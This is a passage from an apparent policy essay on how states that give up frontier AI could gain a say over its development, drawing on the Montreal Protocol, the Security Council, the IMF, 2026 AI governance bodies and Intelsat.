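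Substitutes also made the sacrifice tolerable. A manufacturer could change its coolant and go on selling refrigerators, and richer states promised to transfer the best available alternatives on favourable terms. Some of the replacements, hydrofluorocarbons, spare the ozone layer but strongly warm the climate, so the parties agreed in 2016 to cut those as well. An AI model somewhat behind the frontier could likewise serve hospitals and businesses. A state that held such a model's weights would keep it much as a factory keeps its new machinery, whereas access through a developer's servers can end quickly, as the American order of June 2026 showed. But an older model would not replace a frontier one in a military contest between two rivals.

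The fund's costs were small, and engineers could calculate them. Pledges over 35 years add up to about 1% of the $500 billion that Leicht estimated for an allied frontier model. A state giving up the technology could likewise ask to be reimbursed for idle data centres or cancelled contracts. But it could not estimate the value of lost military or diplomatic influence nearly as confidently, so "agreed incremental costs" would be much harder to agree on. Late payment could also do more harm, because the balance of power might have shifted by the time the money arrived. Paying before each step of the phase-out, or into a deposit that the leading state can't withdraw, would reduce that risk.

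Cheating on the ozone treaty leaves traces in the air. Scientists have measured more HFC-23, a potent greenhouse gas, than countries report emitting. At their November 2026 meeting, the parties responded only by encouraging voluntary data-sharing and asking for more analysis, so detection has not led quickly to enforcement. A secret AI training run would leave no such trace, so states that gave up the technology would need inspectors in data centres or some way of monitoring the chips.

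The double majority could be applied to AI in two ways. States that forgo frontier AI might receive an equal vote over a fund that shares AI's benefits, which would give them no say over training runs, or an equal vote over the limits on training. In the second case, the default when the two groups disagree would matter as much as the number of votes. The Montreal limits stay as they are until both groups agree to tighten them, so a deadlock favours whoever is content with the existing limits. If frontier training were allowed until both groups voted to restrict it, the leading state and its allies could block every restriction. If each new frontier run instead needed approval from both groups, the forgoing states could stop a run by withholding their votes.

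## Seats that leave the giver's veto in place: the Security Council and the IMF

Under the Montreal rule, richer and poorer states can each block the other. Powerful states have also offered others votes or seats while keeping the power to block for themselves alone. In 2010 the United States agreed to move votes at the International Monetary Fund (IMF) towards China and other growing economies, but kept enough to block any major change by itself. In 2024 it backed permanent seats for Africa on the UN Security Council, without the veto that the existing permanent members have. China took the extra votes and also founded its own bank, while African governments still insist on the veto.

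### The American offer to Africa

The Security Council has fifteen members. Britain, China, France, Russia and the United States are permanent members, and any one of them can veto a substantive resolution. The General Assembly elects the other ten for two-year terms, and three of those seats go to Africa. A resolution also needs nine votes in favour, so any seven members can block one by withholding their support, which means the three African members would need four allies to do so.

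The Council can impose sanctions and authorise force under Chapter VII of the UN Charter. In 2025 it adopted 24 resolutions under that chapter, 18 of them about Africa, according to Dominican Republic Post's *UNGA81* (2026).

In September 2024 Linda Thomas-Greenfield, then the American ambassador to the UN, announced support for two permanent African seats in addition to the elected ones. In the discussion that followed, printed in the Council on Foreign Relations' *A Conversation With U.S. Ambassador to the United Nations Linda Thomas-Greenfield*, she ruled out any new vetoes. She said African governments complained that the veto made the Council dysfunctional, and asked why they would want more vetoes. The Taipei Times (2024) reported that an unnamed American official had given reporters much the same reason, that more vetoes would mean more deadlock.

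The worry about deadlock has some merit. If each veto-holder independently let 95% of proposals through, 77% would pass with five holders and 70% with seven. But the argument also counts against the five existing vetoes, and when the moderator asked why nobody abolished those, Thomas-Greenfield answered that no permanent member wanted to give up its veto, "including us". Days later she told journalists that Washington used its veto "to promote the interests of the US government", according to TRT World's *US envoy to UN scrambles to justify vetoes on Palestine's bids* (2024). The United States would have refused Africa the veto whether it feared only deadlock or wanted only to guard its privilege, so the refusal does not reveal which motive mattered more.

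Washington gave up very little by making the offer. New permanent seats require an amendment to the UN Charter, which two-thirds of the UN's members must ratify, including all five permanent members of the Security Council. The United States could therefore back the seats knowing that Russia or China might block them. The US Senate might also block them, since ratification there takes a two-thirds vote. Thomas-Greenfield set no timetable. When asked how other countries could rely on the next administration, she said they would have to "watch and see what happens".

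A new administration took office four months later. Michael Waltz, the current ambassador, described its work at the UN as getting the organisation back to peace and security (*Statement of Ambassador Michael Waltz*, 2026). An election is the most ordinary cause of the type shift problem that Patell and Guest describe.

### Why African governments held out

The African Union settled its position in 2005, in the Ezulwini Consensus. It wants at least two permanent seats, with every right of the present permanent members, and five elected ones. Africa opposes the veto in principle but considers it "a matter of common justice" that all permanent members have it for as long as it exists (as reprinted in African Union, 2008). In the African Union's *Decision on the Reform of the United Nations Security Council*, heads of state later called this position the "only viable option".

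The American announcement did not lead African leaders to drop their 2005 demand. Thomas-Greenfield recalled that the ambassador of Sierra Leone, which coordinates the African position, had called Washington's shift "seismic", so some African diplomats evidently thought it important. Yet in February 2026 the African Union (2026) reported that its leaders had endorsed an "African Model" of the Council, which repeats the demand.

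Sierra Leone presented the model to the other UN members on 20 April. According to the United Nations transcript of that meeting, Kenya's delegate said that insisting on equal rights meant refusing "second-class membership", not supporting the veto, and ruled out interim formulas and symbolic gestures. Sierra Leone's ambassador complained that permanent members had used the veto, or the threat of it, to override African solutions to African crises. Ecuador's delegate wanted to repair the historic injustice to Africa but asked how more vetoes would serve peace.

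The refusal is puzzling at first, because the United States had asked for nothing in return and even a permanent seat without a veto would give Africa more influence than it has now. The Wilson Center's *Africa and the US “Non-Proposal” on UN Security Council Reform*, written later in September 2024, nonetheless warned that African states might reject the idea outright.

African governments object to a permanent seat that ranks below the ones beside it, not to weakness alone. The African Union accepted a weak seat in 2023, when it became a permanent member of the G20, whose declarations bind nobody and where no member has a formal veto. In May 2026 the chair of its Commission cited that seat as proof that global institutions can change, according to the African Union's *AUC Chairperson reaffirmed Africa’s united & principled position* (2026). An AI council in which nobody had a veto might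 offend African governments less than one in which only Washington and Beijing did.

Holding out may also make sense as bargaining. Suppose a full seat is worth 10 to Africa, a seat without a veto is worth 4, and accepting the lesser seat would end the campaign for the full one. If the lesser seat were certain to arrive, Africa should refuse it only if it put its chance of a full seat above 40%, which would be very optimistic. But the lesser seat also depends on five ratifications. If its chance of arriving is only 10%, accepting it is worth 0.4, and holding out is better if the chance of a full seat is above 4%. These numbers are invented, but they illustrate why a government loses little by refusing an offer that the giver probably can't deliver. African governments might have answered differently if the two seats had been ready to occupy.

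### The negotiation in 2026

The General Assembly decided in 2008 to open negotiations on Security Council reform and has renewed them in every session since (United Nations, *Reform of the Security Council*). The United Nations' *Revised Co-Chairs’ Elements Paper* (2025) made a single consolidated model the goal. In June 2026 the chairs circulated a new version. India complained that this version misrepresented the views of most members and asked for negotiations on a text (Jayaraman, 2026, *India Criticizes UN Security Council Reform Paper, Calls for Text-Based Negotiations*).

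Countries without a veto contribute to the delay too. At the April meeting Kenya also asked for negotiations on a text, but the Gambia's delegate said these should wait until all members agreed on the main questions. That September, African presidents and ministers repeated the 2005 demand. Kenya's president, William Ruto, told the Assembly that five nations held a permanent power that the other 188 did not, according to ABC News' *A (permanent) seat at the table of power* (2026).

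Brazil, Germany, India and Japan, which all want permanent seats, have suggested a compromise in which new permanent members would not use the veto until a review fifteen years later had decided the matter, their spokesman said in another United Nations transcript. If the newcomers stayed without the veto when the review reached no decision, each of the five existing holders might be able to keep them that way for ever by refusing to agree. If the newcomers' vetoes instead came into force unless the review voted otherwise, the five would have to win that vote to stop them.

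The veto-holders have given way once before. In 1963 the General Assembly voted to enlarge the Council from eleven members to fifteen. Of the five permanent members, only China, then represented by the government in Taiwan, voted in favour, but all five had ratified the change by 1965. One State Department official, quoted by Thomas-Greenfield, had concluded that the United States would "do better to acquiesce". A large majority can therefore move states that have the formal power to refuse. But the five conceded only elected seats and kept their vetoes, and sixty years later Africa still has only elected seats.

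### Moving votes at the IMF

The IMF lends to countries that run short of foreign currency. A member's votes depend mostly on its quota, the sum it pays in, which is guided by a formula that gives most weight to the size of its economy. Approving a loan takes a simple majority of the votes cast. Changing quotas or amending the IMF's founding articles takes 85% of all votes, so a member with more than 15% can block these decisions alone. Forethought notes that only the United States has that much.

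In 2010 the members agreed to double the quotas and to move more than six percentage points of them to emerging and developing countries. The IMF's tables give these shares of the vote, in percent:

| Member | Before the reform | After the reform |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 16.7 | 16.5 |
| Japan | 6.2 | 6.1 |
| Germany | 5.8 | 5.3 |
| China | 3.8 | 6.1 |
| Russia | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| India | 2.3 | 2.6 |
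| Brazil | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| South Africa | 0.8 | 0.6 |

China gained more than two percentage points, and the United States gave up about a quarter of one. All the other members together still have only 83.5%, so they can't reach 85% without the United States. Brazil, Russia, India, China and South Africa, the original BRICS group, ended up with about 14.1%, slightly too little to block. Five more countries have joined the group since 2024 and brought it to about 17%, which is enough to block only if nearly all its members vote alike.

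A state that accepts a small share in the hope that the leader's share will shrink may find that the leader keeps its veto anyway. As the American share in the IMF fell in the 1970s, the members adopted an amendment, effective in 1978, that raised the threshold for the most important decisions from 80% to 85% and so preserved the American veto.

The 2010 reform was one of those decisions, so it had to wait for Congress. The IMF's members had hoped to complete it by October 2012, but Congress did not approve it until December 2015, and it took effect on 26 January 2016. The new American quota mostly replaced money that the United States had already promised the IMF through a separate credit line, so the expense hardly explains the five-year delay. In return for ratifying a concession the United States had already agreed to, Congress also required the IMF to abolish an exemption under which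 it had made a very large loan to Greece in 2010 despite doubts that Greece could repay its debts.

Later reviews have barely changed countries' voting shares. The review that ended in 2020 did not increase quotas, and the next, completed in December 2023, raised every quota by 50%, which leaves the shares unchanged. China's share is still about 6%, roughly half of what the IMF's own formula would give it. In November 2024 the IMF added a third seat for sub-Saharan Africa to its executive board. Board members cast the votes of the countries that elect them, so the region gained another director without gaining votes.

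### Formal rules and informal control

*Controlling Institutions* (2011), by the political scientist Randall Stone, offers an explanation for why Washington agreed to this despite having much more power than its partners. In ordinary times, Stone argues, the IMF follows its formal rules, and its staff and broad membership decide most things without American interference. When the United States has a vital interest at stake, it bypasses those rules. American officials talk to the IMF's management early and shape the programme before the board sees it. Because the board usually decides by consensus, a loan is mostly settled by the time it gets there.

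According to Stone, both sides gain from this arrangement. The other members get more votes than their strength would earn them, and they get American participation, without which the IMF would be worth much less to them. The United States gets its way when it cares most, but it has to intervene sparingly, because members would stop trusting the institution if they often saw its rules broken. It can give away votes because it does not rely on them in the cases that matter most to it.

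Stone's evidence comes largely from IMF loans in the 1990s and early 2000s. In earlier work on former communist countries, he found that the IMF resumed lending sooner after a borrower broke a loan condition if that borrower received a lot of American aid. Correlations like this could also arise without American pressure. A country that matters to Washington may also be one whose collapse would hurt its neighbours, and the IMF's staff might treat it leniently for that reason. The South Korean crisis of 1997 provides more direct evidence of American pressure. The US Treasury sent a senior official, David Lipton, to Seoul during the IMF staff's negotiations there, and American officials pressed for Korea to open its financial markets.

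Stone's account exposes a flaw in the simple version of the worked bargain. In that version, an exploiting leader would lose 35 by granting a veto over its frontier training runs, and would offer the veto only if it could cut that loss below 30. The calculation assumed that the leader would ignore the veto at random. Suppose the 35 comes from ten decisions, nine on which the leader would lose 1 each if vetoed and one on which it would lose 26. If it ignored the veto at random one time in ten, its average loss would still be 31.5, so it would not make the offer. If it ignored the veto only on the biggest decision, its loss would be 9, so it would. The forgoing state might then see its veto respected nine times in a row and overridden on the training run it most wanted to stop.

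The leading state can intervene in the IMF with little consequence only while the other members tolerate it. Members who object can borrow elsewhere, build up their own reserves or set up rival funds, and the more such options they have, the more the leading state must concede to keep them. States that had given up frontier AI would have fewer such options, so the leading state would have less reason to limit its interventions.

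### China's rival bank

China's president, Xi Jinping, proposed the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank (AIIB) in October 2013, a year after the IMF reform had missed its target date. The bank opened in January 2016, ten days before the reform took effect. Ben Bernanke, the former chair of the US Federal Reserve, said in 2015 that Congress had helped bring the bank about by not acting on the reform.

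The delay probably had some influence on China, but it can't explain most of what China did. The AIIB finances roads, ports and power stations, which makes it a rival to the World Bank and the Asian Development Bank rather than to the IMF. Every president of the Asian Development Bank has been Japanese, and an earlier vote in Congress on IMF quotas would not have changed that. China also had huge foreign reserves to invest and construction companies looking for work abroad. Prompt American ratification would have removed a good argument for the new bank, and perhaps some of its early members, but Beijing would still have had these reasons to found it.

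The closer substitute for the IMF was a $100 billion pool of emergency reserves that the five BRICS countries agreed to create in 2014, but a member could draw only 30% of its allowance unless it also had an IMF programme. China joined the pool as a hedge but kept its seat at the IMF, and in October 2016 its currency was added to the basket that defines the IMF's reserve asset.

The new bank, the AIIB, copied the IMF feature that gives the largest member a veto. Major decisions need 75% of the votes, and China has about 26%, so it can block them alone. Britain still joined in 2015, over American objections, with roughly 3% of the votes, and the Netherlands joined with about 1%, by Forethought's figures. For a modest subscription, they got a say in a new lender and some goodwill in Beijing. Neither had to give up a capability to join, which may be why they accepted a small share of the votes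 while China held a veto.

### What a partial seat can still do

China could hedge because it had the money to found a bank. African governments can't found another Security Council, but they can withhold their approval of the existing one. A forgoing state would be worse placed than either if the agreement took away the programme it might have fallen back on. It would have to keep that programme as a hedge until the seat's powers were in force.

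A permanent seat without a veto would still be useful. Elected members leave the Council after two years, often just as they have learned how it works, while a permanent member would keep its files, its contacts and its place in the drafting. Thomas-Greenfield pointed out that the Council had passed more than 180 resolutions in four years, most of them by consensus after members had negotiated the wording. A permanent African member could shape many such texts without a veto. In an AI body, the equivalent would be seeing draft standards early and knowing which objections had worked before.

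The holder of such a seat can also delay decisions. The Council's sanctions committees work by consensus, so even an elected member can delay a press statement or the choice of a chair. Sierra Leone's ambassador described the quarrels over choosing chairs as a form of veto that every member exercises. These matters are small next to a resolution on war, but a government that can delay them has something to trade. A forgoing state might similarly delay a testing protocol or the appointment of an inspector, then give way in return for a hearing on a planned training run, though it could not stop the run.

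The hope of a better seat later is harder to rely on. China's share of IMF votes rose by more than half because its economy had far outgrown its old share, and even then the change took five years to take effect. African states have waited much longer, with less leverage. Giving up frontier AI would tend to reduce a state's influence over time, so the first offer it receives may well be its best. If the leading state promises stronger rights later, the agreement should bring them into force on a fixed date without a further vote, because a vote would give the leading state another chance to block them.

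## The seats now on offer in AI governance

African governments know what they lack on the Security Council because the UN Charter spells out what a veto does. AI governance institutions are newer and less formal, and most have no voting rule to examine. As of early December 2026, no other state has a formal right to stop or delay a frontier training run in the United States or China. Other governments can read a UN panel's reports, speak at a UN dialogue, attend summits, sign declarations and join groups led by Washington or Beijing.

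### The UN panel and the Geneva dialogue

In August 2025 the UN General Assembly set the terms for two new bodies. One is the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose 40 experts serve three-year terms as individuals, not as government representatives. No more than two may come from the same country. Each year they summarise existing research on the risks, opportunities and effects of non-military AI, in a report that is supposed to inform policy without prescribing it.

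The Assembly appointed the panel's experts in February 2026 by 117 votes to two, with China in favour and only the United States and Paraguay against. An American diplomat told the Assembly that AI governance was not for the UN to dictate. The United States lost the vote but nothing else, because the panel can't enter a laboratory or make a developer hand over data.

The panel is still useful to a government that has no testing institute. A leading state has a reason to slant what it tells its partners, whereas the panel's experts come from many countries and would have to collude to do the same. But they work from existing research, and often only the developer knows the most worrying facts about a new model. The panel ranks as a weak form of being informed on the ladder of voice.

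The other body, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, first met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026. In the European Union's statement to the meeting, *Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026), Roberto Viola of the European Commission called it the first dedicated discussion of AI governance among all UN members. The Assembly gave the dialogue no decisions to make. Its co-chairs write a summary, and governments are due to meet again in New York in 2027. A small state can now put a complaint to both leading states in public, but neither has to answer.

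### What Washington rejects and what it signs

The American government objects in principle to international authority over AI. In September 2025 Michael Kratsios, the president's science and technology adviser, told the Security Council that the United States would "totally reject" international bodies' efforts to assert centralised control of AI. A year later the United States took this objection to the G20, the group of large economies that it chairs in 2026. *The US will ask the G20 not to build anything to govern AI* (Stan, 2026) reported on 1 September that, according to a White House official, the United States would press members not to set up new bodies to oversee AI. Canada had signalled that it would argue for balancing innovation with safety and public trust.

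The G20's ministers met that day and the next in Chapel Hill, North Carolina, and agreed on two texts. In *The Carolina Principles for Emerging Technologies* (G20, 2026), they said that each country should make its own rules for new technologies and "preserve national sovereignty", though it could still join international discussions. They favoured existing rules for each sector and wanted new regulation to cover only what those rules could not. In the longer ministerial statement (G20, 2026), they affirmed that consumers would decide, through free competition, which AI models best met their needs.

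The Star's *US strikes light-touch AI regulation accord with G20 members* (2026) reported that the principles urge governments to avoid creating new regulatory bodies for AI. Neither published text contains such a clause. Other members may have had it removed, or Washington may have decided that the passage on sovereignty was enough. Either way, the missing clause comes closest in current AI diplomacy to a case of a leading state not getting a decision it wanted.

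A G20 seat gives a country only a little influence. The G20 works by consensus, so any member can hold up a sentence in a joint text, but the text is not binding. Stan argues that the wording still matters because national regulators cite agreed language when they act at home. If so, the United States got most of what it wanted, since any government that opposes an international AI agency can now quote a text endorsed by the whole group, including China and Russia. Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's vice-president for technology, told reporters afterwards that it was hard for so many countries to agree, and that governments should also prepare together for attacks by rogue AI models.

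The G20 host also has some control over who attends. In November 2025 President Trump announced that he would not invite South Africa, a full member, to the 2026 summit. The consensus rule gives little protection to a member that is excluded from the meeting.

The ministers' principles now go to the G20's leaders, who will meet in Florida on 14 and 15 December, according to Global Governance Media's *G20 USA The Miami Summit* (2026). Formal adoption there would give the principles more weight but no legal force.

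In their statement, the ministers encouraged all members to promote access to secure and trustworthy AI models, but this line is close to pure cheap talk. Less than three months earlier, the American order against Anthropic had cut off every foreign user of two such models. Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary who co-hosted the ministers' meeting, told reporters that day that he saw no reason to ease American restrictions on chip exports to China.

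American hostility to the UN bodies is hard to reconcile with the argument against the seat. If a panel without powers requires a leading state to give up nothing, even an insincere one should readily support it, yet this administration voted against it. Perhaps Washington expects weak bodies to acquire stronger powers, as Moscow expected NATO's nuclear fleet to. Or perhaps opposing the UN pleases the president's supporters, so backing the panel would have hurt him politically for reasons unrelated to AI training runs.

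In both cases, other governments would learn slightly more from the offer of a seat in a global AI body if it came from this administration than if it came from a friendlier one, though they might learn only that Washington had changed its mind about the UN. The administration may also be divided, since Curi (2026), in *Trump's AI team fractures over strategy against G20 backdrop*, described it as split at home while it asked the world to follow its lead on AI policy.

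### Pax Silica and the AI summits

Washington is more willing to offer places in groups that it leads. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a partnership to secure supplies of minerals, chips, energy and other inputs to AI. Japan, South Korea, Singapore, Britain, Israel and Australia were among the first to sign its declaration. Qatar, the United Arab Emirates and India signed early in 2026. The group also has a Declaration on AI Opportunity. Both declarations are political statements, not treaties, and Pax Silica gives its members no vote on what American developers train or release.

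Members can expect to be consulted about supply chains, and they may get investment or a better place in the queue for chips. The United States gives up some officials' time and promises cooperation that it could later withdraw. Several members make equipment or components that the American AI industry would struggle to replace, which gave them bargaining power. Judging by the founding declaration, they used it to get business and goodwill rather than influence over frontier AI. That may have been a sensible choice, particularly for a government that never expected to be offered more.

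The AI summits are open to more countries but commit them to less. The first was held in November 2023 at Bletchley Park in England, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. Later summits took place in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi. The host chooses the guests and guides the drafting of the text, and each government decides only whether to sign it.

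Any invited state can refuse to sign a summit statement, but a refusal matters much more when it comes from a leading state. Stan recalls that at the Paris summit in February 2025 Vice-President JD Vance warned against paralysing AI with regulation, and that the United States declined to sign the closing statement. Without the United States, such a statement no longer covers most of the developers it was written for, whereas a small country's refusal means only one fewer signatory.

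The most substantial result of the summits is a set of promises by companies. In Seoul in May 2024, sixteen developers, including China's Zhipu AI, promised to publish safety frameworks with thresholds for intolerable risk, and not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below those thresholds. A company that kept this promise might one day stop a training run that its government wanted. But each company sets its own thresholds and judges whether it has stayed below them. Governments that attended the summit can quote the promise if a company breaks it but have no right to enforce it.

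### What China offers

In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its provisional headquarters, and Xi Jinping promoted the idea to Asian and Pacific leaders that autumn. Chinese officials present it as a way for developing countries to share in AI and help write its rules. They also say the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. In September 2026 Trump called for leaving AI "exactly where it is". Gold (2026) noted in *White House is isolated in brushing off AI safety* that even Xi's position contrasted with Trump's.

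The contrast with Washington calls for caution because looking more responsible benefits a Chinese government that would never let outsiders limit its training runs as much as one that would. So far, China has given up almost nothing by offering its support. It voted for a panel that can't inspect a Chinese laboratory and joined the G20 consensus that governance should remain a matter of national sovereignty. Accepting foreign inspectors, or letting outsiders test Chinese models before release, would be much better evidence, because a government that intended to evade oversight would have a lot to lose from either.

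In September 2026, the leaders of Norway and Finland circulated a more demanding text, an appeal for mandatory testing and a possible international institution. China had not signed it by the day after publication. Its absence proves little, because Beijing may have disliked the mostly European sponsorship or may not have been asked to sign. But the appeal can't count as evidence of Chinese willingness.

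Before joining the Shanghai organisation, a government would want to know from the charter who controls the budget, whether China alone can block decisions, and whether members may discuss one another's frontier training. At the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, China gave other countries votes and kept a veto for itself. If it did the same here, it could block resolutions about its own AI while allowing those about other countries' AI.

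Clingendael's *Trusted AI Partnerships* (2026), a brief from the Dutch institute of international relations, argues that both leading states seek global influence through technology and standard-setting. A new organisation would suit that purpose even if its members never influenced its decisions. For many poorer states, China's most valuable offer is its open-weight models rather than a seat. Once a government has downloaded one, Beijing can't switch it off, though it can stop releasing new ones. Washington has offered nothing through Pax Silica or the G20 that is as hard to take back.

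### What other governments have asked for

The appeal from Norway and Finland is the best evidence of what non-leading states want, because they wrote it themselves. The President of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), published on 21 September, contains three requests from the president of the European Commission and leaders or ministers from 20 countries, including Germany, Canada, Australia, Singapore, Kenya, South Africa, Türkiye and the United Arab Emirates.

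They wanted companies to accept mandatory testing before deployment, and evaluation by independent experts with enough access to judge the risks. They wanted governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents. They also asked UN members to "explore creating an international institution" that could set standards, enable verification and convene states when models cross certain capability thresholds.

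Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, counted 21 signatory countries a day later and listed the United States, China, Britain, France, Japan and India as notable absentees. Britain's absence was odd, since its prime minister, Andy Burnham, had said that week that he wanted to broker a global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency. In November Britain and Norway agreed to work together on AI, including its international governance (Cabinet Office, *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence*, 2026).

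These governments did not ask for much blocking power. An institution that convenes states after a model has crossed a threshold would bring them together to discuss a system that already exists. Testing would be mandatory, but the signatories did not say who could forbid the release of a model that failed, or what they would do if the companies or the leading states ignored them.

The argument about offers that are easy to make also applies to the call. A government prepared to keep untested models out of its market could sign it, and so could one that would never risk a quarrel with Washington. American officials can't tell the two apart from their signatures, so they have good reason to discount them. To make its request credible, a signatory would have to do something that a government unwilling to act would avoid, such as passing a law that takes effect if the companies refuse.

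The Paris Call followed seven weeks later. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, the Netherlands and Norway), ten companies and four civil society organisations as signatories on 9 November. By the next day the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) also listed Japan, Sierra Leone and Britain. The Dutch copy, unlike the Canadian one, includes "verification" among the results the signatories consider urgent, but neither copy explains who would verify what.

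Neither leading state's government signed, but Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI did. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down their models, including during training and internal use, but each developer would decide when to use them. Support for independent evaluation has several qualifications, including that it should be "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that already allowed some outside testing may not have had to change anything. The signatories also left the oversight of safety standards to national authorities, so the American government, which did not sign, would oversee the standards for OpenAI's training runs.

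The governments that joined can expect more disclosure about models and incidents, which puts them on the second rung of the ladder. They also agreed to build on a network of government testing institutes, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. The American institute belongs to the network, which gives other members a working contact inside a leading state. Members compare methods for testing models, but have no say over whether a company releases a model that does badly in testing.

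The table places each body by the strongest influence it gives other states over frontier training and deployment.

| Body | How it decides | Highest rung for other states | What it cost the leading states |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN scientific panel | Experts write a yearly report | Informed, from existing research | The United States lost a vote; China paid nothing |
| UN dialogue | It doesn't; the co-chairs summarise | Invited | A public hearing of complaints |
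| AI summits | Each government signs or stays out | Invited | Little, and nothing for a state that doesn't sign |
| G20 | Consensus on non-binding texts | Consulted, with power to block wording only | Possibly one clause that Washington wanted |
| Pax Silica | No common vote | Consulted, on supply chains | Officials' time and revocable promises |
| Proposed Shanghai organisation | Depends on its charter | Invited, unless the charter gives more | So far, a proposal and a headquarters |
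| Paris Call | Each signatory carries out its own promises | Informed | Nothing, since neither government signed |

### How one government has read its position

The Netherlands signed both appeals, and its documents show unusually directly how much protection a non-leading state thinks its voice provides. On 16 June 2026, four days after the American order against Anthropic, two members of the Dutch parliament proposed a motion. In *Motie van de leden Klos en Dassen*, Klos and Dassen (2026) argued that the availability of AI should not depend on unilateral decisions by other countries. They asked the government to take the lead in Europe in creating the conditions for frontier models, including computing power, research and talent.

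Other members asked the government whether Dutch and European users had lost access abruptly because of a domestic American decision, without any European say or means of appeal. Aerdts (2026) answered yes for the government on 31 August, in *Antwoord van staatssecretaris Aerdts*. A year of summits would not have given a Dutch minister a better answer.

In July, between the motion and that reply, the Dutch government's *International strategy for safe and responsible AI transition* (2026) set out its aims to work with partners abroad on safe and fair AI and to strengthen Europe's own AI capacity. So the Netherlands is taking every seat available while trying to depend on them less. Europe has economic reasons to want its own models in any case, but the motion's timing and wording suggest that the cut-off was also a concern.

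### Whether other states should seek influence at all

Anton Leicht, a Carnegie fellow who doubts that the allies will build a frontier model together, also calls it unrealistic for other states to seek influence over how the leading states develop their models. Events in 2026 largely support him. Washington rejects international authority on principle, China endorses it without accepting any, and the governments asking for more have not said what they would do if refused. A middle-sized state has limited diplomatic influence in Washington, and might gain more by using it to ask for reliable access to models or for help defending its networks against them.

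The opposing argument is that partner states' bargaining power will never be greater than it is now. The leading states still need foreign suppliers, sites for data centres, customers and skilled people. A leader that pulls far ahead may need these less, which would make its partners' threats to go elsewhere less convincing. Acemoglu and Robinson make the same argument about the franchise, that the poor had to obtain the vote while the elite still feared them. On this view, governments that settle for access today will have nothing left to trade when they later want a say.

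The disagreement is partly about how fast this power is disappearing. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a government can press Washington hard for only one thing. Guaranteed access is worth 5 to it and it has an 80% chance of getting it, so the expected value of asking for access is 4. A real power to hold up dangerous training runs is worth 40, but the chance of getting it is only 12%, so the expected value is 4.8. If that chance falls by a quarter each year, it will be 9% next year and the expected value will be 3.6. The government should therefore ask for the power now, but settle for access if it has waited a year. Leicht would presumably put the chance well below the break-even point of 10% already, in which case asking for access is better at any date.

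The calculation also assumes that a government has to choose. Signing the September call did not prevent anyone from seeking access to American models, because signing required so little. A government does have to choose when it threatens to withhold something, since it can't use the same threat to get two things. States might improve their odds by acting together, but they would have to agree on what to demand. The members of Pax Silica and the signatories of the Paris Call only partly overlap, and their interests differ at least as much.

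Some influence over AI developers does not depend on an offer from a leading state. Under the EU's AI Act, the European Commission can require a developer to restrict a general-purpose model in the European market or withdraw it. This power does not cover training runs or a developer's internal use of a model in California. The Star reported that the Trump administration has used tariffs and other measures to press the EU to ease its digital rules. Washington has not applied similar pressure over the wording of summit declarations, which suggests it thinks the EU's rules, rather than the declarations, could bind its companies.

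So Leicht's objection is strong against attempts to gain influence by attending more meetings, but weaker against states that already control something a leading state needs, or that could insist on shared ownership of a frontier project before it begins.

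## Majority control with reserved decisions: Intelsat and an AI project modelled on it

The closest precedent for a jointly owned frontier AI project is Intelsat, the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization, which built and ran the first global system of communications satellites, starting in 1964. The United States held most of the votes, but it needed the agreement of some of its partners to decide certain important matters. Decisions that need more than an ordinary majority, or the consent of named members, are called reserved decisions. In January 2026 the philosopher William MacAskill proposed that the United States and its allies build advanced AI under the same arrangement.

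### Why Washington shared its satellites

The United States could have built the network alone. It led the world in communications satellites, and the first successful joint European launcher, Ariane, did not fly until 1979. Comsat, the company Congress created in 1962 to run the network, raised $200 million from investors and ordered the first satellite before any other country had joined.

According to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar, Washington committed to an international system without consulting its partners or facing much pressure from them. It wanted a quick victory over the Soviet Union in the space race and influence in developing countries. Without government involvement, AT&T, the dominant American telephone company, would probably have built a network mainly for the rich countries that made most of the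 calls. Washington also needed foreign governments to build ground stations or allow others to build them.

The Europeans considered threatening to build a rival system, concluded that they lacked the technology, and bargained as a bloc for the best terms they could get. The Americans insisted on bringing in Canada, Japan and Australia as a counterweight.

Intelsat's founding treaty, reprinted in the UK Treaty Series as *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gave each member a quota that set its share of both the costs and the votes. The negotiators based the quotas on estimates of international telephone traffic.

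| Member | Share of votes in 1964 (%) |
|---|---|
| United States | 61.0 |
| Britain | 8.4 |
| France | 6.1 |
| West Germany | 6.1 |
| Twelve other Europeans | 9.9 |
| Canada | 3.75 |
| Australia | 2.75 |
| Japan | 2.0 |

When new members joined, existing quotas shrank in proportion, but the newcomers together could never hold more than 17%. The American share, which started at 61.0% under the treaty, therefore could not fall below about 50.6% (61.0 × 0.83). Forethought gives a starting share of 60.1% and a floor of 50.5%, but a 60.1% start would have allowed the share to drop to 49.9%, so the treaty's figure fits better with a guaranteed majority.

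### Who could block

Intelsat's governing committee tried to decide unanimously and otherwise voted by simple majority, which the United States had by itself. The treaty reserved fourteen matters, including the type of satellite, the budget, launches, large contracts and the prices users paid. Approving any of these required votes exceeding the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points, so the United States, with 61%, needed the support of partners holding another 12.5%.

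If 60 days passed without agreement, 8.5 points were enough to decide some of these matters, namely the satellites, budgets, contracts and launches needed to get the first global system working. The table applies both rules to the original quotas.

| Who refuses | Votes left to add to the American 61% | When 12.5 are needed | When 8.5 are needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Britain, France and West Germany | 18.4 | Passes | Passes |
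| Canada, Australia and Japan | 30.5 | Passes | Passes |
| All the Europeans | 8.5 | Blocked | Passes |
| All the Europeans and Japan | 6.5 | Blocked | Blocked |
| The United States | Not applicable, since the others hold only 39 | Blocked | Blocked |

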